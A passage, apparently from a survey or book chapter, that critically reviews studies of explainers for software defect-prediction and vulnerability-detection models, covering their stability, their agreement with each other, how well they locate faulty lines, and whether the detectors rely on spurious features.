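Deleting whole statements helps keep the syntax valid but can change whether the code is vulnerable. If a version of `read_name` has the line `if (len > sizeof name) return -1;`, removing that line leaves code that compiles but contains the overflow, so a good detector's score should rise. The explainer would report that the check lowers the score, which is correct and useful. But the score could also rise if the detector had only learned to associate `if` statements with safe code. Because the deletion changes both the text and the correct answer, it can't distinguish between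 these two detectors.

Removing edges from a code graph can also produce a graph that no program has. In `read_name`, for example, CFExplainer can delete the data-flow edge for `len` but keep both lines it connects. A developer would fix the function by adding a comparison, which creates new nodes and edges. The counterfactual may direct the developer to the right place, but it does not describe the repaired function's graph.

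### Access and guarantees

Cao and colleagues list compatibility with the model among the main factors in how researchers choose an explainer. For example, researchers who can access a model only through a company's API usually can't use its attention weights or gradients.

| Method | Input | Output | Access needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features or tokens | A signed weight for each | Model outputs | None beyond the measured fit to its own samples |
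| SHAP | Features or tokens | A signed share for each | Model outputs and background data | Exact values sum to the score minus the baseline |
| PyExplainer | Features of a code change | One rule | Model outputs and training commits | None outside its synthetic commits |
| Formal explainer | Features | A minimal sufficient set | Complete logical description of the model | Proof that the set fixes the class |
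| Attention | Tokens | A non-negative weight for each | Internal weights | Each set of weights sums to 1 |
| Gradient × input | Token vectors | A signed score for each token | Gradients | None for changes larger than tiny ones |
| Integrated gradients | Token vectors | A signed score for each token | Gradients and a reference input | Scores sum to the difference from the reference output |
| GNNExplainer | Code graph | A subgraph | Gradients | None; the search may stop at a local optimum |
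| CFExplainer | Code graph | Edges to remove | Gradients | None, unless the user checks that the verdict flips |
| SIVAND | Tokens or characters | A shortened program | Model outputs | Same prediction, and removing any one remaining unit changes it |

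## Do explanations stay the same when they should?

ActiveMQ is an open-source Java program that passes messages between other programs. Two defect-prediction models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, labelled its file `ActiveMQConnection.java` as buggy. LIME picked ten features to explain each prediction, but only two appeared on both lists, and at different ranks. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, 2021) gives this example as a reason to distrust the explanations.

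This reason is weaker than it looks because the two models were different. *Stability* means that an explainer gives the same explanation when nothing relevant has changed, so what a stability experiment shows depends on what the experimenter changed.

### Two models, one verdict

Shin and colleagues used 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. They started with 65 measurements of each file, such as its length and its number of commits, and kept the 22 to 27 that were not strongly correlated with each other. They trained pairs of models that differed in one respect, took the files that both models classified as buggy, and compared the top ten features for each model. They did this with both LIME and BreakDown, an explainer that adds a file's features one at a time and attributes to each the resulting change in the prediction.

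| Difference between the two models | LIME: features shared | LIME: rank difference | BreakDown: features shared | BreakDown: rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data rebalanced or not | 61% | 5.3 | 71% | 4.1 |
| Type of classifier | 56% | 5.7 | 64% | 4.8 |
| Release used for training | 52% | 6.2 | 59% | 5.2 |
| Project used for training | 48% | 6.4 | 51% | 5.9 |

Shin and colleagues tried five ways of rebalancing, which evens out the numbers of buggy and clean files. The classifier row compares logistic regression with five other types of classifier.

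The rank difference is the average number of places a feature moved, counting 10 places for a feature missing from one list. This penalty makes up most of the total. In the classifier comparison, LIME's lists differed in 4.4 features out of ten, so missing features account for 4.4 of the rank difference of 5.7. The features on both lists moved about 2.4 places on average.

Two lists of ten features picked at random from the same 22 to 27 would share 37% to 45% of their entries on average, so LIME's 48% for models trained on different projects is barely better than chance. Shorter lists exceed chance by more. When Shin and colleagues repeated the rebalancing comparison with only the top five features, LIME's lists shared 52%, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

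Shin and colleagues conclude that both explainers are unreliable, but the comparison can't establish this, because faithful explanations of two models can differ even when the models make the same prediction. Suppose one model flags changes of more than 100 lines and another flags changes to more than five files. Both flag a change of 300 lines in eight files, but the faithful explanation is the number of lines for the first model and the number of files for the second.

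The results are evidence against reading these explanations as facts about the file. `ActiveMQConnection.java` contained the same bugs whichever model the team trained, but a developer told that the file is risky because of its many commits might have been given a different reason if the team had chosen a different classifier.

### The same model, explained again

If the model and the input stay fixed, any variation in the explanation comes from the explainer. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2020) had already tested for this on the same 32 releases in *An Empirical Study of Model-Agnostic Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*. When they regenerated LIME's explanation of a prediction, the median rank difference was 7. BreakDown gave exactly the same explanation every time, and so did LIME-HPO, their version of LIME with automatically tuned settings.

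In the table, BreakDown's lists changed only because the models did, while LIME's figures reflect both the change of model and LIME's own randomness. Shin and colleagues never reran LIME on an unchanged model, so their results don't show how much of the change was random.

The evidence from the reruns is limited, however. Awal and Roy (2024) report in *EvaluateXAI* that Jiarpakdee and colleagues regenerated the explanation 100 times, but for only one randomly chosen case. Awal and Roy ran PyExplainer and LIME ten times each on one commit that a model had given a 77% risk. LIME produced two explanations, which contained the same rules arranged differently. PyExplainer produced four. One attributed the risk to a line count below 11, another attributed it to a line count above 11, and one run returned a blank screen. The commit's actual line count was 11, so a developer could have received opposite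 advice from two runs.

In their larger test, Awal and Roy found PyExplainer inconsistent in 86% of cases and LIME in 78%, which is less alarming than it sounds. For each explanation, they changed the features in the direction the explanation indicated and recorded how far the model's probability moved. They then compared these movements between pairs of runs. They counted a comparison as inconsistent if the difference was statistically significant, as it was in 31 of 36 comparisons for PyExplainer and 28 of 36 for LIME. All 36 used data on duplicated code and review comments, not defects.

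A significant difference can be tiny. Awal and Roy also report Cliff's δ, which for two runs X and Y is

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where X and Y are values drawn at random from each run. LIME's largest value, ignoring the sign, was 0.07, and by Awal and Roy's own scale anything below 0.147 is negligible. PyExplainer reached 0.34 when it explained a logistic regression, which is large enough to matter.

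### One model, several explainers

Two explainers can also give different results for the same model without either being wrong. In the invented risk model from the previous section, a large change raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and adding an inexperienced author raises it to 0.60. BreakDown's greedy method starts with the feature with the larger effect on its own, so it gives size 0.20 and inexperience the remaining 0.30. SHAP gave size 0.30 and inexperience 0.20. Both attributions sum to 0.50 but rank the features in opposite orders.

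*Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (Roy, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) studied such disagreements in defect prediction. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to a gradient-boosting model, a combination of many small decision trees. It used data from the same nine Java projects and took its measures from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explainers have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the common features with the same rank, and *sign agreement* counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction.

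For one file, LIME and SHAP chose the same five features but gave only one of them the same rank, so feature agreement was 5/5 and rank agreement was 1/5. SHAP ranked the number of deleted lines second, and LIME ranked it fifth. Across the projects, explainers differed on rank far more often than on sign. Differences in rank are less serious, especially when scores are close. In the file above, LIME's fourth and fifth features both had a weight of 0.06, so their order means little.

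SHAP and BreakDown agreed most, and LIME and BreakDown least. Roy and colleagues suggest that this is because SHAP's and BreakDown's scores must add up to the prediction, while LIME's need not. That may be part of the reason, but two explainers can meet this condition and still rank features differently, as the invented model shows.

Two explainers can agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement is not evidence that they are faithful to the model. *Order in the Court* (2021), which examines whether agreement is a suitable way to evaluate explainers, cites an earlier finding that LIME and SHAP both tended to pick a token with zero contribution as the most relevant.

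Human raters could choose between conflicting explanations, but they might not favour the more faithful one. *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (Ledel and Herbold, 2022) describes a plan for three raters to score LIME and SHAP explanations of a language model's predictions. The model would label 3,092 reports from software projects' issue trackers as bugs or not, and the raters would see both explanations of each prediction side by side. They would judge whether the highlighted words were related to the prediction, unambiguous, connected to each other and informative about the model. Ledel and Herbold expected SHAP to score higher. Such ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks, and if a model relies on a spurious feature, a faithful explanation may look less sensible than an unfaithful one.

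### Graph-based vulnerability detectors

The experiments so far mostly concern models with a short list of measured features. In *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead tested explainers on four detectors that use code graphs, DeepWukong, Devign, IVDetect and Reveal. The six explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which scores nodes by combining gradients with the network's hidden features. All six performed poorly on effectiveness, stability under slight changes to the detector's parameters, and robustness, meaning whether similar vulnerabilities received similar explanations.

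This stability test is fairer than swapping a logistic regression for a decision tree, because a detector that has hardly changed should have nearly the same explanation. Methods that alter the input and observe the output gave the most stable explanations, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the methods being model-agnostic. Gradients can change a lot even when outputs barely change. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a model's output never changes it by more than 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 1. A method that relies on the slope at one point could then give a very different explanation of almost the same model.

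The robustness results are harder to interpret. The most consistent explainers were those Hu and colleagues call "instance-independent", presumably ones like PGExplainer that learn from many graphs instead of starting afresh on each. But a poor detector might recognise one overflow by its array and a similar one by a variable name. Faithful explanations would then differ, and an explainer that gave similar explanations for both would hide the detector's fault.

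*Coca* (2024) reports that small perturbations, or even random noise, can easily change the output of explainers such as LIME and SHAP. It also reports that vulnerability detectors tend to learn quirks of their datasets, so an explanation may reveal only a spurious correlation.

### Repeatable and still wrong

An explainer that attributed every prediction to the file's length would give the same explanation on every rerun, but explanations have to vary between inputs to be informative. Jiarpakdee and colleagues found that a feature ranked first for one prediction could rank 21st for another prediction by the same model.

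Less trivial explainers can also be consistent but wrong. Multiplying each input by its gradient involves no randomness, so it gives the same scores every time. If a detector is saturated, those scores can be near zero for two `memcpy` calls that its prediction depends on.

LIME's rules were more consistent than PyExplainer's in Awal and Roy's reruns, but following them often failed to change the prediction. On data from mobile apps, Awal and Roy moved the features one to three standard deviations past the thresholds in LIME's rules. For every type of model except a decision tree, this reversed fewer than 29% of the correct predictions. This is a strict test, since a feature can influence a prediction without being able to reverse it alone, and some of the altered commits may have been impossible. Still, a developer who followed the rules to clear a warning would usually have failed to clear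 it.

An explanation can be repeatable and faithful but still fail to identify the bug. Shin and colleagues took ten correctly predicted buggy files from each of the nine projects and traced them to their bug reports and patches. None of the explanations from LIME or the perfectly repeatable BreakDown matched the root cause. For example, `ActiveMQConnection.java` had an incorrectly used variable and an incorrect condition, but LIME's explanations listed features such as the number of commits. A better explainer would not have helped, because the models' inputs contained no information about individual variables or conditions.

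### What the remedies fix

More samples reduce random variation. Suppose that inexperience alone adds 0.19 to the invented risk score instead of 0.10, so that a change with both features scores 0.69. A linear fit that counts all four combinations equally gives size a coefficient of 0.30 and inexperience 0.29. If the explainer fits the line to 100 random combinations, it ranks inexperience first in about a quarter of runs. With 5,000 it almost never does, because the random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. But however many samples the explainer takes, the line predicts about 0.64 for the change that scores 0.69. Similarly, Ledel and Herbold cite work showing that SHAP's explanations become more stable with a larger set of background examples.

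LIME-HPO, which tunes LIME's settings, produced the same explanations on every run and improved the fit of the local model by 8% on average. The better fit is the more informative result, because fixing the random seed also makes ordinary LIME repeat exactly, but that only hides the variation. PyExplainer's local models were more accurate than LIME's, as Pornprasit and colleagues showed, but its explanations varied more between runs.

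Formal explainers prove, without sampling, that the features they choose are enough to determine the model's prediction. But one prediction can have several such explanations, as in Yu and colleagues' income example, so the result could depend on the order in which the software tried the features. Scoring each feature across all the minimal explanations removes this dependence. Explanations of two different models can still differ, and the scoring should not force them to agree.

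Roy and colleagues instead combine the explainers. XMENTOR, their plug-in for the code editor VS Code, merges the feature lists from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, favouring features whose rank and sign most of the explainers agree on. Of the 37 practitioners who tried it, 32 preferred the merged list as their default view. When GPT-5 graded the explanations from 1 to 5, XMENTOR scored slightly higher than the others on completeness and relevance, but SHAP scored higher on clarity, 3.81 to 3.75.

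Neither test checked the merged list against the model. In Roy and colleagues' worked example, the final five features include one to which both LIME and BreakDown gave zero weight. Voting also favours explainers that resemble each other. SHAP and BreakDown agree most often, so they will tend to outvote LIME, even when LIME is right. A developer who sees only the merged list isn't warned that the explainers disagreed, although XMENTOR lets users switch back to the separate lists.

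## Do explanations point to the faulty lines?

One security flaw in curl, a program for transferring data over networks, came from an arithmetic error that its developers fixed by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. The detector Reveal correctly flags the old function as vulnerable, but none of the five explainers that Cheng and colleagues applied to that prediction highlighted the faulty line.

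Repeating this check on many functions gives an explainer's *localisation accuracy*, which is how often the code it highlights includes the known faulty lines. This tests whether explanations are correct about the code, which a stability test does not do.

### Scoring the highlights

Suppose a function has 20 lines, two of them faulty, and an explainer highlights five. The line it ranks third is faulty, but it misses the other faulty line. The table shows this explanation's scores on the usual measures, along with the average scores for five lines picked at random.

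| Measure | Definition | This explanation | Five random lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 1 if any of the five highlighted lines is faulty, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Precision | Share of the highlighted lines that are faulty | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Recall, or coverage | Share of the faulty lines that the explainer highlights | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Overlap | Lines that are both faulty and highlighted, divided by lines that are either | 0.17 | 0.09 |
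| First rank | Position of the first faulty line in the list | 3 | 2.9, ignoring misses |

Top-5 accuracy is the easiest measure to do well on. Highlighting lines at random succeeds almost half the time here, and would succeed more often if the function were shorter or had more faulty lines. A top-5 figure therefore means little without a random baseline.

First rank can also mislead, because Li and colleagues leave out any faulty statement that the explainer did not select. An explainer that ranks a faulty line first in one function and selects no faulty lines in nine others therefore gets a perfect average of 1.

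### Which lines are at fault?

Labelling faulty lines by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually treat the lines that a patch deleted or modified as the faulty ones. But a patch is only one way to fix a fault. The bounds check that would fix `read_name` is a new line, so under this rule the original function has no faulty line. If another developer instead fixed the overflow by enlarging the array to 255 bytes, the faulty line would be the array's declaration.

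Cheng and colleagues separate *triggering lines*, where the fault takes effect, from *fixing lines*, which the patch changed. One of their examples copies 99 bytes out of a 50-byte buffer. The copy is the triggering line, and the fixing lines are the three that allocate and fill the buffer. They also wrote two other repairs for the program. One shrinks the destination buffer. The other limits the copy, so the triggering line is also the fixing line.

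For patches that add lines, Li and colleagues accept any highlighted statement that has a data or control dependency on an added line. This rule is reasonable but generous. Their explanation of the Linux driver flaw counts as correct because it includes a call that depends on the added check, although it omits the first of the two copies that cause the fault.

Patches also contain changes unrelated to the fault, and some labels are wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that found labelling error rates of 20% to 71% in real-world vulnerability datasets. They excluded one dataset, D2A, because the audit judged more than two-thirds of its samples to be inaccurately labelled. *Coca* uses D2A to score its explanations, on the grounds that D2A marks the statements leading to each vulnerability and is more reliable than patches. D2A's labels come from warnings by Infer, a conventional program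 analyser, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Infer. The *Coca* team had two security experts check vulnerability labels, which should have removed some of the false alarms.

### Results from 2021 to 2024

The early studies tested detectors that are small by today's standards, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the problems these studies found in the test still apply.

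In 2021 Li and colleagues trained their detector IVDetect on two datasets and ran it on a third, Big-Vul, which links C and C++ functions to the patches that fixed them. They then used GNNExplainer to explain why IVDetect had flagged the vulnerable functions it caught. GNNExplainer's top five statements included one relevant to the patch in 67% of cases. Its accuracy was, in relative terms, 12.3% to 400% higher than that of attention weights and 9% to 400% higher than that of gradients. A gain of 400% means five times as many correct explanations, so in that comparison the weaker method could have been right at most 20% of the time. Li and colleagues did not compare GNNExplainer with random highlighting.

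Cheng and colleagues compared explainers with random highlighting, and the results look much worse. They tested ten explainers on seven detectors, using Big-Vul and SARD, a public collection of test programs with known flaws. They also calculated the highest coverage possible with the number of highlights allowed. When GNNExplainer explained IVDetect on Big-Vul, its coverage of the fixing lines was only 1% to 4% better than random. On the same data, all five graph explainers did worse than random for Reveal and Devign. The best result for triggering lines was about 80% coverage, by Grad-CAM on the detector DeepWuKong, but the other four graph explainers were worse than random in most cases. Coverage and top-5 accuracy are different measures, so these results do not contradict the 67%, but they suggest that much of it could be due to chance.

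Chu and colleagues compared seven explainers on four graph-based detectors, again on Big-Vul. Each explainer selected eight edges, and an explanation counted as a hit if it included any statement that the patch deleted or modified. CFExplainer's explanations were hits in 54% to 61% of cases, depending on the detector. Its precision was only 13% to 14%, so the patch left about six of every seven highlighted statements unchanged.

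Across all seven explainers and four detectors, the hit rate varied from 37% to 61%, but precision stayed between 11% and 14%. This suggests that the explainers with more hits mostly highlighted more statements, which is possible because eight edges can connect up to 16 statements, or far fewer if they share statements. If patches changed about an eighth of the statements in a typical function, random highlighting would be just as precise. Chu and colleagues had no random baseline, so their results don't rule this out.

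An explainer's objective affects which errors it makes. *Coca* compares explainers on 10,000 correctly detected vulnerabilities from D2A. For one version of Reveal, GNNExplainer had 23% precision and 47% recall, while a version of GNNExplainer that looks for counterfactuals had 39% precision and 35% recall. This makes sense because code that is sufficient for a prediction can include plenty of harmless context, while the smallest change that reverses the prediction may involve only part of the fault. *Coca*'s own explainer optimises for both objectives and had 50% precision and 58% recall.

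### Fine-tuned language models

By 2025 many detectors were language models fine-tuned on labelled functions. In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) trained three of them, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on each of three datasets. They tested the nine detectors on Big-Vul functions, about 1,000 of them vulnerable. They scored the code tokens using attention weights from the first layer, attention weights from the last layer, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. They then summed the token scores in each line and rescaled the sums to give each line a relevance r between 0 and 1.

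Their measure, *detection alignment*, is a soft version of overlap that needs no cut-off for what counts as highlighted:

DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

The sums are over all lines l of a function, and gₗ is 1 if line l is faulty and 0 otherwise. A perfect explanation scores 1.

The detectors trained on Big-Vul or Devign scored between 0.08 and 0.14 with every explainer. These include LineVul, which was designed to locate vulnerable lines, and two detectors that classified functions very well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.91 and 0.93. Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without vulnerabilities drive most of the correct predictions.

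The scores are low and may be no better than chance. An explainer that gave every line a relevance of 0.5 would score 0.09 on a 20-line function with two faulty lines. The detectors trained on Devign provide a rough check. Their F1 scores on Big-Vul were 0.10 to 0.13, close to the 0.1 or so that a program would get by calling every function vulnerable, yet their alignment was as high as that of the detectors with F1 scores above 0.9. In five of the six detectors trained on Big-Vul or Devign, first-layer attention aligned best. The model computes those weights before it has combined information across the function, so they are unlikely to explain its prediction.

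Two features of the study lower the scores further. A vulnerable function scores 0 if the detector misses it, so the scores mix detection with localisation. The models also read only the first 510 tokens of each function, so no explainer could highlight faulty lines after that point in the 426 vulnerable functions that were longer.

Detectors trained on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset, had alignment scores close to zero, at most 0.011. The vulnerable functions they missed explain only part of this. CodeBERT's F1 score of 0.17 means that it caught at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. Its best alignment score was 0.0001 across all vulnerable functions, so its average on those it caught was at most about 0.001. Pintore and colleagues do not explain why the alignment was so low.

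### Meta's highlighted hunks

Liu and colleagues had better labels than any of these studies. For each outage, a main reviewer, usually the author of the change, marked the lines that caused it, and three other engineers checked the labels. The team kept only cases in which the main reviewer was highly confident. This makes the labels more trustworthy but probably leaves out the outages that were hardest to trace.

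The highlights come from the attention weights in the last layer of the fine-tuned Llama 3 risk model. Liu and colleagues score each line by averaging these weights over the attention heads and then over the line's tokens. A hunk's score is the sum of its 20 highest line scores, and a file's score is an average. Tokens in files that look like tests don't count.

Summing the line scores favours longer hunks. If every line had the same score, a 20-line hunk would score twice as much as a 10-line hunk, whatever the code did. The cap of 20 lines limits this advantage but does not remove it.

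A change counts as covered if the highlighted code includes at least one line that the experts marked.

| Highlighted code | Share of changed lines to review | Share of changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| Top 20 lines | 15.2% | 42.3% |
| Top 30 lines | 22.8% | 53.9% |
| Top hunk | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| Top 2 hunks | 26.3% | 53.9% |
| Top 3 hunks | 38.2% | 64.4% |
| Top file | 41.9% | 50.0% |
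| Top 2 files | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Top 3 files | 78.6% | 92.3% |

Liu and colleagues chose the top two hunks as the best compromise. The top 30 lines covered as many changes with slightly less code, but those lines can be scattered through the change, and an engineer has to read the surrounding code to understand them.

Liu and colleagues describe the highlights as a measurable improvement on the existing tool, which highlights nothing. Random highlighting would also improve on that tool, so attention should be compared with chance. That comparison depends on how many lines the experts marked in each change, which the paper does not report. If they marked one, highlighting a random 26% of the lines would cover about 26% of the changes, and attention did about twice as well. If they marked more, the success rate of random highlighting rises quickly. The figures in the table imply an average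 change of about 132 lines. In a change of that size with three marked lines scattered at random, 30 random lines would include at least one of them 54% of the time, the same rate that attention achieved. Lines that cause the same outage probably tend to be close together, so the true baseline for three marked lines should be lower than 54%.

The review percentages probably make the highlights look better than they are. Liu and colleagues define the figure as the average of each change's percentage. But every row of the table implies the same average change size, which suggests they divided the average number of highlighted lines by the average change size. Thirty lines are 23% of a 132-line change but 75% of a 40-line one. Averaging the percentages would therefore give higher figures for both the amount of code to review and the chance of hitting a marked line at random.

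Highlighting the largest hunks would be another useful baseline. If every line were equally likely to cause the outage, the two largest hunks would cover more outages than any other two because they contain the most code. A fair comparison should let both methods highlight the same number of lines. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the 53.85% comes from attention and how much from the length of the hunks it selects. The file-level results look close to what size alone would give, since the top file covers 50% of changes and contains 42% of the lines.

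The sample is also small. If the test set contained 26 changes, as the figures suggest, the two hunks covered 14 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 71%. On this evidence, the line and hunk highlights probably do better than chance, but by an uncertain margin.

### Bad explainer or bad detector?

A low localisation score can result from a poor detector or a poor explainer. If a detector flags every `memcpy` call and the real fault is an arithmetic error ten lines earlier, a faithful explainer scores zero. An unfaithful explainer of an excellent detector could also score zero. High scores are ambiguous too, because an explainer that always highlighted `memcpy` would do well on buffer overflows, whatever the detector had computed.

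The triggering line may do little to help even a good detector tell vulnerable code from repaired code. Both versions of `read_name` contain the triggering call to `memcpy`, and they differ only in the check that the vulnerable version lacks. Cheng and colleagues make this point about detectors trained on such pairs. An explainer that can highlight only existing code cannot mark a missing line.

The prompt for Meta's model includes the title, summary and test plan of a change as well as the code. If a careless test plan produced the high score, the tool would still highlight two hunks of code.

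Measuring the faithfulness of the same explanations can separate the two causes. Cheng and colleagues removed the seven tokens that each explainer ranked highest and measured how much the detector's probability of "vulnerable" fell. The table gives their results for TokenLSTM, a detector that reads a function as a sequence of tokens.

| Explainer | Fall in probability, SARD | Coverage of fixing lines, SARD | Coverage of fixing lines, Big-Vul |
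|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.57 | 23% | 9% |
| LIME | 0.65 | 17% | 7% |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 17% | 4% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 17% | 4% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 22% | 7% |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 11% | 5% |
| Best possible | – | 85% | 30% |

All five explainers found tokens that affected the detector's predicted probability far more than random ones did, but most of those tokens were not in the fixing lines. SHAP and DeepLIFT covered the fixing lines best, but the tokens they chose had the smallest effects on the probability. This suggests that the detector is the main problem, although deleting tokens also breaks the code, which can lower the probability for unrelated reasons. Cheng and colleagues argue against relying on this measure for vulnerability detectors, because changes unrelated to the fault can also reverse a prediction.

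Chu and colleagues also measured how often removing the highlighted part of the graph changed the detector's prediction. CFExplainer did best on all four detectors, as expected, since it searches for such changes. On one detector, GNNExplainer included a patched statement as often as CFExplainer did, in 61.25% of cases, but removing the part it highlighted changed the prediction less often. An explainer can therefore be more faithful to the detector without being better at finding faults.

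*Coca* varies the explainer and the detector separately. It trains a hardened version of each detector on functions rewritten without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. It then applies the same explainers to the original and hardened detectors. One of the explainers, P2IM, works much like SIVAND. The table gives the average overlap between the explanations and D2A's labelled statements for the detector Reveal.

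| Explainer | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| P2IM | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| *Coca*'s explainer | 34.4% | 45.0% |

Hardening the detector alone raised P2IM's score by 7.4 percentage points. Replacing P2IM with the better explainer raised the score on the ordinary detector by 5.4 points. At least in this case, both the detector and the explainer contributed to the low score, and a study with only one detector would have attributed all of it to the explainer.

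Cheng and colleagues changed the detectors in a more targeted way, by retraining them on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from SARD. The two functions in each pair had the same number of lines, so they differed mainly in the fixing lines. The retrained detectors should rely more on those lines, so a faithful explainer should highlight them more often. For Reveal, coverage by Grad-CAM's top seven nodes rose from 40% to 68%, and coverage by DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP rose from 73% to 80%. GNNExplainer barely changed, and PGExplainer fell from 65% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues infer that explainers based on gradients, or on breaking down the score, follow the detector better than those that search for a mask.

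This inference needs independent evidence that retraining worked. For Reveal, the evidence suggests that it didn't, since masking the fixing lines lowered the model's score by 0.18 before retraining and by only 0.15 afterwards. TokenLSTM is a more convincing case, because the effect of masking its fixing lines rose from 0.53 to 0.59 and SHAP's coverage of them rose from 21% to 34%.

Liu and colleagues could run a similar comparison on Meta's highlights by also computing highlights with Llama 3 without fine-tuning on past changes. If these covered just as many outages, Meta's highlights would reflect how the original model distributes its attention over code rather than what the risk model learned about outages.

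## What do models respond to when the code is changed?

Researchers can test a detector without an explainer by changing the code, running the detector again and checking whether its prediction changes when it should. An explainer's mistakes therefore can't affect the result.

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, reproduce a SARD program with the same fault as this simplified function:

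```c
void copy_ten(void) {
    int source[10] = {0};
    int *data = alloca(10);
    memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
    printf("%d\n", data[0]);
}
```

The call to `alloca` reserves 10 bytes, but `memcpy` writes ten integers, which usually take 40.

| Edit | Effect | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `data` to `buffer` | None | Still "vulnerable" |
| Add `if (0 == 1) return;` at the top | None, because the condition is never true | Still "vulnerable" |
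| Change `alloca(10)` to `alloca(9)` | The overflow grows by one byte | Still "vulnerable" |
| Change `alloca(10)` to `alloca(10 * sizeof(int))` | The overflow disappears | "Safe" |

Renaming a variable and adding dead code are *behaviour-preserving* edits, which should not affect a detector's verdict. Correcting a wrong buffer size is a *fault-changing* edit, which should reverse it. A fair test needs both kinds, because a detector that calls everything vulnerable would pass a test made up only of behaviour-preserving edits.

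### Early warnings from explanations

Explanations first led researchers to suspect that detectors relied on spurious features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke et al., 2019) examined VulDeePecker, an early neural detector that reads snippets of at most 50 tokens. The explanations highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggested that the detector had overfitted to its training data.

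The highlights alone are weak evidence, because the explainers disagreed. One snippet copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlighted the copy and scored the earlier call that fills the source buffer as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted that call as important. Removing either explainer's top tokens lowered the detector's confidence by almost the same amount on average, so this measure of faithfulness doesn't favour either explainer.

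VulDeePecker replaces numbers in the detector's input with placeholders, and in this snippet 50 and 100 both become `INT0`. The detector therefore could not compare the two sizes, even though the difference between them is the root cause of the vulnerability.

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found that existing detectors' performance dropped by more than 50% in a realistic setting. The paper attributes the drop to duplicated training data, an unrealistic share of vulnerable code and overly simple models, such as those that read only tokens. Pintore and colleagues cite it as evidence that detectors' scores often depend on spurious correlations.

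### Detectors that ignore the repair

Das and colleagues wrote rules that find ten types of fault in SARD programs, such as a buffer shorter than the number of bytes written to it. Their tool, VIPer, edits each program to either keep or remove the fault. They checked a sample of 363 files by hand. They used the edits to test five detectors trained on SARD.

The table shows the share of edits that each detector responded to correctly. The first two columns of figures are averages that count each type of fault equally.

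| Detector | Fault remains | Fault removed | Buffer size corrected, as in `copy_ten` |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 99% | 28% | 32% |
| Reveal | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepDFA | 98% | 11% | 0% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 94% | 30% | 0% |

On average, the detectors still called the code vulnerable after about 84% of the repairs, and LineVul's results were exactly those of a program that always outputs "vulnerable". The detectors' near-perfect results when the fault remained therefore don't show that they understand the code.

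SySeVR's 30% is also less impressive than it looks. For double-free faults, where a program releases the same memory twice, it changed its verdict on 92% of the repaired programs, but also on 36% of the edited programs that still had the fault. Das and colleagues' combined score hides such problems because it pools both kinds of edit. DeepWukong's combined score averages 88% for overflows, although the model recognised fewer than half of the repairs for every type of overflow.

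Some edits that don't change the code's behaviour had large effects. Replacing variable and function names with placeholders lowered LineVul's precision by 68% but hardly changed its recall. LineVul must have started flagging many safe functions as vulnerable, so it had probably been using names to recognise safe code. SySeVR replaces names with placeholders before training, and its precision fell by only 7%.

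Adding `if (0 == 1) return;` to every function lowered DeepWukong's recall by 29% and Reveal's by 21%, but did not affect DeepDFA, which uses only data flow. Das and colleagues suspect that the SARD dataset caused the drops. In 326 SARD files, a dangerous call is "repaired" by adding an impossible condition such as `if (5 != 5)`, and a detector trained on those files could learn that impossible conditions indicate safe code.

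This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because Reveal reacted similarly on functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, two real projects that are unlikely to contain many impossible conditions. Das and colleagues recommend removing these conditions from the training data. Retraining Reveal without them would show how much of the effect they cause.

### High scores on faulty labels

SARD's programs are mostly artificial, but datasets taken from real projects have problems too. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier using only word counts. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

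| Dataset | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 | F1 from calling everything vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 86% | 96% | 9% |
| Devign | 62% | 68% | about 65% |
| DiverseVul | 11% | 48% | 10% |

The last column, which is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, shows that only the Big-Vul result is striking. On Devign, word counts scored lower by this measure than labelling every function vulnerable, and the best published model scored only slightly higher. Word counts also include some legitimate clues, such as calls to `memcpy`. Risse and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that published detectors rely on the same clues as their classifier.

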